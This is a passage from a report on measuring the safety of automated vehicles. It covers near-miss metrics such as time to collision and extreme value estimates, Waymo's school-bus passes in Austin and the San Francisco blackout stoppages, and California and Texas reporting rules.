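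The operator has to compare the survey with the total number of complaints. Asking the same 1,000 people about their own complaints would not work, because at that rate the 50 who noticed would probably include nobody who had complained. The operator should also survey quiet neighbourhoods separately, since one citywide figure would hide differences like those in New York.

The operator also needs to run the survey before launch, because some people already lose sleep to trucks and, as the office survey shows, many are dissatisfied with the temperature at work. It should repeat the survey every so often, especially after publicity. If complaints double but the survey result barely changes, more people are probably complaining about the same amount of harm.

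Surveys have gaps too. The people who answer them may be the same people who complain, so interviewers have to make an effort to reach the others. A survey also can't count people who haven't noticed a harm, such as slightly dirtier air, and it will usually miss a rare one. If a controller injures ten of the 100,000 adults, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, so the operator may first learn of the injuries from a complaint.

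## Near misses and other early signs of danger

A controller often comes close to injuring someone several times before it does. Cameras and vehicle sensors can record these near misses, so the operator need not wait for a crash or a complaint. But it is hard to establish that a fall in near misses means fewer people will get hurt.

### Measuring a near miss

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing:

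$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If a car is 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 m/s faster, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. This calculation assumes that both cars keep their present speed and direction. Two cars travelling 3 metres apart at 30 m/s therefore have no TTC, because the gap isn't closing. Yet the driver behind could not react in time if the car in front braked hard.

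*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. If a pedestrian clears the point at 12.0 seconds and a car gets there at 13.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. A PET of zero means contact. PET measures what happened, whereas TTC is a forecast. PET works only where the two paths share a point.

A *hard-braking event* occurs when a vehicle slows more sharply than a set threshold, such as 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) stops in 5 seconds. Hard braking is easy to count because it requires only the vehicle's own speed, but the count includes stops for red lights and omits near misses in which nobody braked. The threshold also has to suit the vehicle. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) takes maximum decelerations of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for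 trucks from recordings of German highways, where a threshold of 4 m/s² would therefore have caught no trucks.

### From near misses to a crash estimate

The simplest way to estimate crashes is to count near misses and assume that a fixed share of them end in contact. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an alternative, *extreme value theory*, which uses how close the near misses came instead of a fixed share. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the risk of floods higher than any on record.

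Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, applied it to rear-end conflicts at three intersections in Surrey, Canada. The procedure has six steps:

1. Film the intersection, extract each vehicle's path with software and calculate the PETs, discarding any above 4 seconds.
2. Put a minus sign in front of each PET, so that closer encounters have higher values and contact is at zero.
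3. Choose a threshold $\mu$ and treat the encounters above it as extreme.
4. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to these encounters. It has a scale $\sigma$, which sets how widely they spread, and a shape $\xi$, which sets how quickly the tail dies away.
5. Extend the curve to zero to get the risk of contact, $R$.
6. Calculate this risk for each cycle of the traffic lights, add up the results and scale them from the hours filmed to a year.

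The risk in the fifth step is

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{\xi\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose that $\mu$ is −1.5 seconds, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\xi$ is −0.3. Then $R = 0.1^{3.33}$, or about 0.00046. If 10,000 encounters a year come closer than 1.5 seconds, about 5 of them should end in a crash. If $\sigma$ is 10% larger, the estimate rises to 34 crashes. If it is 10% smaller, the curve ends exactly at zero, so the estimate is zero crashes. Yue and colleagues' fitted values of $\sigma$ were uncertain by about this much.

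The threshold matters for a similar reason. If it is too strict, too few encounters remain to fit a curve, and if it is too lax, ordinary driving shapes the part of the curve that is supposed to describe danger. Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by using only the worst encounter in each period, such as one traffic-light cycle, but this discards a lot of data.

Extreme value theory also assumes that the hours filmed are typical of the year and that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate. For traffic, the second assumption means that a crash has to be a slightly closer version of a near miss.

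The method is attractive because it is fast. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, by Songchitruksa, used eight hours of video of traffic at selected intersections and found a promising relationship between the estimates and past crashes, but with large uncertainty. A simulation experiment suggested that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. The method also does not need crash records, which helps operators of new fleets. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to TTC in simulated traffic. An operator could do the same before launch, though the near misses would be only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

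Yue and colleagues checked their predictions against insurance records from 2013 to 2015. The table shows crashes per year, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first method estimates the threshold together with the rest of the curve. The other two set the threshold first, either by inspecting graphs or by a regression on traffic conditions.

| Intersection | Observed | Best joint model | Threshold from graphs | Threshold from regression |
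|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Ave & 128 St | 4.7 (2.6–7.8) | 5.3 (0.0–51.9) | 23.8 (0.5–390.1) | 44.1 (9.7–173.9) |
| 72 Ave & 132 St | 0.3 (0.0–1.9) | 0.0 (0.0–2.1) | 0.2 (0.0–257.2) | 6.5 (0.0–67.3) |
| Fraser Hwy & 168 St | 3.3 (1.6–6.1) | 3.5 (0.0–37.9) | 357.2 (24.6–1,267.8) | 198.8 (47.3–647.9) |

The best model's central estimates are impressively close to the observed crash rates, given only 11 hours of video. But its interval for the first intersection runs from no crashes to 52 a year, which is too wide to help a city decide whether to rebuild the intersection. Choosing a threshold from graphs gave an estimate for the third intersection that was more than 100 times the observed rate.

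A close fit to the near misses did not guarantee a good crash estimate either. The regression method matched the distribution of near misses best at all three intersections, yet it overestimated crashes by a factor of 9 to 60. An operator without crash records would have had good reason to choose it. The validation is also small, and its data are inconsistent. Yue and colleagues report 43 crashes and 3,310 conflicts in their text, but the counts in their table add up to 25 and 1,920. The observed crash rates above match the table's 25 crashes.

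### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent a proportionate number of major ones. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. For example, a refinery can prevent most slips and finger cuts without making an explosion less likely.

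Traffic data don't support a fixed ratio either. The cameras recorded about three-quarters as many conflicts per hour at the second Surrey intersection as at the third, but the second had one crash in three years and the third had ten. If each of Tesla's 25,731 phantom-braking reports counted as an accident without injury, Heinrich's ratio would imply about 86 major injuries, but investigators identified no collisions.

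The same near miss can also carry different risks in different places. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) examines Dhaka, where pedestrians routinely cross through moving traffic and accept very small gaps. Standard extreme value estimates predicted too many crashes there, so the researchers added a correction for habitual risk-taking. This made the estimates more realistic for Dhaka, but another city would need data on local behaviour to make a similar correction.

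However, near misses are useful to an operator if they rise and fall with crashes, even if the ratio between the two varies from place to place. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, cite two tests from earlier research: near-crashes should arise in a similar way to crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated.

A study mostly by researchers at Google applies the second test by comparing hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches as reported crashes did. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as road type, ramps and the number of lanes, stretches with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states.

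The effect was much larger in Virginia than in California, with coefficients on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate of 0.23 and 0.02 respectively. If these are natural logarithms, a stretch with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. With so many stretches of road, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that local traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference. They don't state the deceleration threshold they used, so another operator cannot apply their result directly.

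One of their examples, a freeway junction in the San Francisco Bay Area, helps with the first test, about causes. Cars joining and leaving US-101 there have about 100 metres to cross paths. The site had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways. The short merge plausibly causes both the crashes and the hard braking. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites similar evidence from eight intersections with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. Drivers who brake that far back have probably met an unexpected queue, which is also how many rear-end crashes begin.

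These studies show that hard braking can identify dangerous roads, but not that it can identify dangerous software. Li and colleagues compared recent braking with crashes from earlier years, so they could detect only lasting causes, such as a badly designed merge. If a new version of a controller brakes hard twice as often as the old one on the same roads, it might be more dangerous, or it might be reacting to hazards that the old version missed.

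### How a learned controller can break the link

A controller can endanger people in the vehicle behind even while it keeps a safe distance from everything ahead. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. The road ahead is clear, but the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² because a pedestrian is standing on the kerb. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap will have shrunk to 6.6 metres and will be closing at 4.5 m/s, which gives a TTC of about 1.5 seconds. The robotaxi's log will show no short TTC ahead, and no hard braking if the threshold is 4 m/s². To find the near miss, the operator would also have to calculate TTC for the car behind.

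Thresholds based on human drivers may also be wrong for software. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has no time left at a TTC of 1.5 seconds. Software that starts braking within 0.2 seconds still has 1.3 seconds left, so the same TTC is less alarming. The thresholds can also understate the danger. A robotaxi that has failed to detect a pedestrian may pass 3 seconds behind them by luck. Most people would consider that encounter harmless, although the software did nothing to prevent a crash.

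Extreme value estimates are particularly unreliable when some pedestrians go undetected. Suppose a robotaxi leaves at least 2 seconds between itself and every pedestrian it recognises, but fails to recognise one in 100,000. The time gaps in ordinary encounters form a smooth distribution that ends well short of contact, so the estimated crash rate could be zero. When the robotaxi doesn't recognise someone, it doesn't slow down for them, and whether it hits them depends on where they are. Such a crash is a different kind of event from the ordinary encounters, which violates the method's assumption that the process is smooth. Human drivers sometimes fail to see people too, but their lapses of attention probably vary more in length and so produce more intermediate cases.

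### Metrics that rank the same driving differently

Singh and colleagues, working for NHTSA, compared 33 safety metrics published between 1967 and 2022. For metrics that give a graded score, they took pairs of moments and checked whether two metrics agreed on which was riskier. On average, these metrics agreed 52% of the time on recordings of ordinary German highway traffic and 66% of the time on test-track data with many collisions and near misses. Metrics that only label a moment safe or unsafe agreed more often, at 73% on the highway and 92% on the track. Both kinds of metric agreed less on ordinary driving, which makes up most of what a fleet records.

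The track data also allowed a comparison of individual cars, most of them production models with driver-assistance systems. The table gives four of the measures for the five cars with enough data and shows the worst result in each row in bold.

| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (per 100,000) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | **2.87** |
| Share of moments with TTC under 3 seconds | 3.8% | 15.3% | **20.3%** | 5.4% | 16.5% |
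| Share of moments when the car could not avoid a crash within 1 second if the car ahead did its worst | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% | **1.2%** |
| Estimated chance of leaving the conditions in which the car had stayed safe | 0.28% | 0.40% | 0.81% | **1.64%** | 0.55% |

Car 4 had no collisions and Car 6 had some, yet Car 4's TTC was short almost three times as often. A buyer comparing the two by TTC would have chosen the wrong one. The worst-case measure in the third row correctly picked out Car 7 and Car 5, but it also ranked Car 4 below Car 6. The results cover only five cars in deliberately dangerous tests, which is not enough to choose a best metric, and Singh and colleagues do not recommend one.

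Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions built into the formulas. In one test, the worst-case measure indicated that a collision was close because it assumed the car ahead might brake at 6 m/s². That car's braking never reached 1 m/s², and no collision occurred. A metric based on a United Nations regulation classed as unsafe any car following another at more than 60 km/h, which included much of the German highway traffic. An operator that reports a single metric should therefore explain the metric's assumptions and check whether another metric would reverse the result.

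### What makes a leading indicator worth keeping

An operator should check that an indicator predicts harm in the kind of comparison it will be used for. To judge whether a software update is safe, for example, the operator should check whether earlier versions with more near misses went on to have more crashes on similar roads. A correlation across roads, like the one Li and colleagues found, would not show this. The operator should choose the threshold before looking at the crashes, because if it tries enough thresholds, one will usually appear to work. It should also read the crash reports to see whether the crashes began in the same way as the near misses.

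The indicator must also occur often enough to reveal a change. If an event normally happens once every 10,000 miles, the rule of thumb suggests that detecting a doubled rate takes only about 100,000 miles of driving. This assumes that the events are independent, whereas ten hard stops at the same roadworks in one afternoon are closer to a single event.

Connected vehicles make it easy to collect data on many harsh driving events. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) uses 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events that insurance devices recorded in Milan over six weeks. But a large number of events doesn't make an indicator valid. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) uses data from more than 700,000 vehicles, but the data describe driving behaviour, not verified crashes. The researchers also removed the top 1% of events by g-force for statistical consistency. Operators should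 examine such events separately, because some may be real collisions.

Finally, it should be hard to improve the indicator without making the driving safer. Suppose a developer earns a bonus for reducing hard braking, with the threshold at 4 m/s². If the controller brakes at 3.9 m/s² instead of 4.1, the event is no longer counted, but the car needs about 2.5 metres more to stop from 20 m/s. The operator could detect this by keeping all the deceleration values, which would show a cluster of stops just below the threshold. Checking TTC would show whether the gentler braking had brought the car closer to the vehicle ahead, and checking it for the vehicle behind would show whether the controller had shifted the risk there.

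## Harms that leave no crash record

A robotaxi can block an ambulance without causing a crash or near miss, and its log may show only that it was waiting for instructions. Operators can look for such harm in records of traffic violations, stopped vehicles, interference with emergency services, and times when a person took over driving or helped the car remotely.

| Record | Usual keeper | Suitable exposure | How the figure misleads |
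|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of traffic law | Police; school districts with cameras on their buses | Encounters in which the law applied, such as stopped school buses | It covers only places where an officer or camera was watching |
| Stopped vehicles | The operator; city complaint lines; transit control rooms | Hours in service | It depends on the minimum length of a stop and on who restarts the car |
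| Interference with emergency services | Dispatchers and fire crews | Encounters with emergency vehicles or scenes | Crews write least when they are busiest |
| Takeovers and requests for remote help | The operator | Miles or trips | The operator decides what counts |

### Human takeovers and remote help

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report their miles and *disengagements*, or switches out of autonomous mode, each year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a definition that counted a switch only if the technology had failed or safety required someone to turn it off. Under that definition, a company had to judge whether safety had required each takeover. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains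 the new rules, describes the old report as covering every deactivation, including "precautionary or routine interventions". Companies that followed different readings would have filed very different counts for the same driving.

Suppose two companies each test the same software over 100,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until the car is about to break a rule or hit something, and they take over 20 times. If each company reports every takeover, the first has one disengagement per 500 miles and the second has one per 5,000. The second company looks ten times better even though its drivers took more risks, and it could improve its figure further by testing on quiet streets.

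The disengagement reports also covered only testing. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo did not have to file them for its public service, which was providing more than a million trips a month in the state by September 2025.

The DMV dropped the report after companies objected that test drivers often switch off the automation for routine reasons. A takeover now counts only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This removes many harmless events, but the company still has to classify each takeover. If a car misreads a police officer's hand signal while every component works as designed, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

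A car with no driver on board can request *remote assistance*. A remote assistant answers the car's queries or suggests an action, but does not steer. Senator Markey (2026) asked seven companies about these workers, and the companies refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. Even inside a company, the rate of requests is hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that the software handles more situations well or that it has become overconfident. The operator should also have a second person check a sample of the assistants' answers, because a prompt answer can be wrong.

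### School buses in Austin

Such an answer contributed to one of a series of incidents in Austin, Texas, where the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Federal regulators first looked into Waymo's behaviour around school buses after one of its cars passed a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025. A media report prompted NHTSA to open the evaluation on 17 October, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

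Austin's school district had a more systematic source, because its bus cameras photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. School Bus Fleet reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 passes by Waymo cars by early December. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in a letter that it had updated the software to fix the problem.

Waymo made another update on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers and refused the district's request to suspend service. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

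Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by NTSB, the federal accident investigator, the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. In a log of remote requests, the episode would probably have looked like an answered query, after which the car drove on.

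Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 passes by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. The NTSB later added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. These later cases show that the recall did not eliminate the problem, but it is unclear whether it reduced the rate, because the December and January counts differ by only about four passes and the schools had a holiday in between.

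The counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars did better than people, as the company claimed. The district recorded thousands of violations that school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But Austin has far fewer Waymo cars than human-driven ones, so the fair comparison is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which a vehicle failed to stop.

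A camera that photographs only violators does not record how many cars encountered a bus with its stop arm extended. The district could report when and where its buses extended their stop arms, and Waymo could check which of its cars were nearby. To get a rate for human drivers for comparison, someone would also have to watch a sample of the video and count the drivers who stopped.

### The San Francisco power cut

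On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars remained at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

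Videos and news reports revealed the stalled cars that evening, but Waymo did not at first say how many there were. At a conference on 9 January, its representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported the figure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area. They had made 1,593 stops that counted as *stoppage events*, which the CPUC defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

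That is nearly two stops per car, though Waymo objects that the number overstates its effect on traffic. Some cars may have stopped because of congestion or other drivers, and more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) also reports that Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. These points are fair, but the count can also understate the effect, because a car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes adds one to the total, just like a car that waits for two minutes.

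The DMV instead defines a *vehicle immobilization* as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. On the evening of 20 December, people had to retrieve cars about 63 times, and some of those cars had parked out of the flow of traffic. No more than about 63 events that evening therefore meet the DMV's definition, compared with 1,593 under the other state agency's.

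San Francisco's records show how some of the stops affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency found them in calls to the city's complaint and emergency lines and in reports from the fire department and transit operators. In seven of the incidents, a stalled car blocked a transit vehicle, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

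About one incident was reported for every 38 stoppages. This ratio is only a rough measure of under-reporting, because many of the stops may have bothered nobody and a quarter of the incidents involved several cars. But the SFMTA considers its count of transit delays far too low, because staff were busy keeping the service running and reported more cases to controllers than anyone recorded.

The city's records also differ from Waymo's account. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but fire crews who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of their way. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents. An ambulance that encountered a disabled Waymo car after 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late.

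Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company. An operator tracking dispatchers' wait times would have had more than six months' warning that its staff could not handle a surge.

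Waymo has since set an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests. The alarm gives early warning, but only of problems caused by dead signals. Koopman, the safety engineer, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. After an earthquake, cars might ask for help because of rubble or blocked streets even where the traffic lights still worked. An alarm on the total number of waiting requests would cover these cases too.

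### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and told developers to make handling them a priority.

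The letter contains no count, dates or exposure data, and no account of how the agency learned of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had got worse or the fleets had just grown. Morrison's main argument does not depend on the trend, because cities have fires and road accidents every day, and a car that cannot recognise them has a fault even if it rarely encounters one.

Little is publicly known about how developers responded. Morrison promised to arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, but did not ask them to publish replies. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that Waymo declined to comment and that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation, which might have produced figures, as the one into Tesla's phantom braking did. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes one step from the same month,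 when Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

Robotaxis can also take up emergency services' time without blocking anyone. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that companies don't publish figures on sleeping riders or emergencies during rides. Austin officials mentioned 250 such incidents in San Francisco in 2025. A count of blocked ambulances would omit all of these, although each may occupy a dispatcher and perhaps a crew. Tracking the number of incidents per ride would show whether the problem is growing faster than the service.

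### Test drivers' injuries

Hard braking can injure people inside a car even without a collision. In late summer 2026, TechCrunch published workplace injury data it had obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the data show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025.

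Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, mostly from hard braking. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked without explanation. A federal crash database would not normally include such an injury, because the car hit nothing.

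These data can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because nobody has published the hours that the test drivers worked and, as Engadget notes, OSHA's reporting requirements are narrow. The injured people were also employees. A passenger with whiplash has no employer to report it, so these records can't be used to tell whether customers have had the same injuries, but they are a good reason for the operator to ask its passengers.

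California now requires companies to report some hard braking during testing. A *braking event* occurs when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher slows at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s. Zoox test drivers described hard braking at almost any speed. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes at 7 m/s² for a full second on a street with a 25 mph limit could hurt its test driver, but the company does not have to report the event.

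### How an operator can get these records

In Austin, San Francisco and the test-driver case, the most useful evidence came from organisations that had collected it for another purpose. Austin's bus cameras also catch human drivers, dispatchers log calls to send ambulances, and employers record injuries because labour law requires it. Waymo could not set the cameras' threshold for taking a photograph or decide which calls to log. But the records omit encounters that went well, and staff had no particular reason to note that a robotaxi was involved.

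An operator can improve both the supply and the quality by agreeing on a regular exchange of data before it starts service in a city. The SFMTA finds that companies cooperate best with local agencies while they are waiting for a permit, so a city should also ask at that stage. The agreement could include these sources:

- **School districts:** a weekly list of the time, place and number plate for each violation by the operator's cars, without pictures of children, plus the times and places at which stop arms were out.
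- **Fire and ambulance services:** a single button in the dispatch software to mark that an automated car was involved, so that a crew can add the details after the emergency.
- **Transit control rooms:** the time and location of each blocked vehicle, and how long it waited.
- **Contractors:** every injury to a test driver or depot worker, with the vehicle and time, so that engineers can examine the braking data.

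In return, the operator could tell the city where its cars stop and for how long. It should also keep its own log of hotline calls, including how long it took for someone to answer and for the car to move, and compare this with the dispatchers' log.

Two independent lists can show roughly how much both have missed. If the operator finds $n_1$ incidents, the fire department finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

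$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the operator logs 40 incidents of blocked emergency vehicles, the fire department logs 30, and 12 are in both logs. The operator found 12 of the fire department's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. The two logs together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are in neither. The estimate will be too low if both organisations tend to notice the same serious cases, such as a car that blocks access to a large fire for half an hour. It also depends on accurate times and locations, because failing to match two records of the same incident makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

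Some incidents will appear only on the fire department's list, and engineers should look at these first. The car may have classified the stop as normal waiting or failed to detect the siren. Either would be a reason to change how the operator logs such events.

### What California and Texas require

California's new DMV rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The reports a company must file depend on which permit it holds, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

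| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Within 5 days, with updates and monthly reports | The same | The same |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | No | Quarterly, only for cars that rely on a person to take over |
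| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | No |

Crash reporting began at once, monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so these data cannot yet show a trend. An immobilization report must state how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before a person moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV previously learned of these incidents only from social media and news reports.

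The extra details are useful because a total can combine stops with very different causes. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. An engineer can learn little from those stops about how the cars handle ordinary traffic, whereas the simultaneous stops in a power cut point to a weakness in the whole fleet.

The list of things a robotaxi company in public service must report to the DMV is quite short. The company does not have to report hard braking, although it carries far more members of the public than a test fleet does. The DMV's reports also do not include a count of requests for remote help. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer within 20 seconds, as may have happened in Austin, the car drives on and there is no immobilization to report.

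Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to write a *notice of noncompliance* when they see an automated car break a traffic rule. The Assembly's paper dates this power to 1 January, but the DMV's memo and a legal summary by Inside Global Tech give 1 July. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency might never learn of a notice that a company failed to forward. It should therefore compare the companies' notices with police records from time to time. The rules specify no penalty for a notice.

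Other rules deal with the problems dispatchers had in San Francisco. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer their emergency line within 30 seconds. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that when officials declare an area off limits in an emergency, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also take smaller steps, such as cutting a company's fleet or its hours.

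The CPUC has separate requirements. Its November 2024 decision defined the two-minute stoppage event, and Waymo reports data on stoppages to the commission every quarter. In August 2025 the CPUC opened a wider review of its rules for driverless passenger services, during which Waymo and San Francisco argued about the power cut.

Texas acted after robotaxis there also blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. The state can withdraw a licence, and a response plan should make clear whom a fire crew can call. Neither produces a regular count of incidents by itself, so Austin's bus cameras and dispatch records will still be useful.

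### Cost, confidentiality and comparability

Companies told the DMV that some of the reports it first proposed would take too much staff time. The agency partly agreed. It dropped a requirement to explain every factor behind each braking event and kept mostly fields that a computer can fill in, such as location, speed and the type of object the car detected. It can still ask for more information about a particular incident. These reports take much less work to prepare, but a list of detected objects will not show that the car mistook steam for a wall. The DMV could get some of this information without adding much work by asking companies to fully explain a random sample of events.

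Companies also feared that the public would misunderstand large numbers. The DMV accepted that many hard stops are safe and appropriate, and narrowed the definition of a braking event so that these stops would not make a careful car look dangerous. But the 35 mph limit excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most common. The agency could have collected all the events and published separate figures for each type of road.

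Waymo makes a similar objection to the CPUC's stoppage count. It argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can know whether a remote assistant's help was necessary. San Francisco replies that its staff and the company could do the review together and look for patterns, such as repeated stops near a fire station.

San Francisco cannot see where Waymo's vehicles stop or for how long, because Waymo claims confidentiality for its reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo voluntarily released the total for 20 December but said it was not giving up this claim for other data. The city argues that the stops take place on public roads and that cities need the facts to plan for disasters. It also fears years of litigation like the disputes over ride-hailing companies' data.

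Waymo may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since detailed locations could help a competitor work out where its cars wait for customers and might reveal where individual riders went. But a city can plan for an earthquake without publishing exact locations. Waymo could give emergency planners the full data under a confidentiality agreement and publish monthly totals by district and duration. The company objects that a raw total misleads, but this would be more convincing if it released the figures that distinguish a two-minute wait in traffic from a blocked ambulance.

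Voluntary disclosure can also make the more open company look worse. Axios reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Critics cannot calculate how often a rival's cars stop per mile if the rival publishes neither its miles nor its stops. California's common templates and mandatory mileage reports should reduce this disadvantage, although companies will still be hard to compare if one operates downtown and another in the suburbs.

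## Measuring effects on people and places outside the objective

A bus camera or a dispatcher's log can show that something happened, but not whether it would have happened anyway. If 90 trucks an hour use a side street near a controlled freeway exit, the controller's effect is the difference between 90 and the number that would have used the street if the controller had never run. Nobody can measure that second number, so the operator has to estimate it from a baseline.

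### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline is the same street before launch, but this comparison attributes to the controller everything else that changed in the meantime. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to question Waymo's value to cities. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in crashes in 2019 and 109 in 2023, but pedestrian deaths also rose nationally over those years. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. The article gives the increase as 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.

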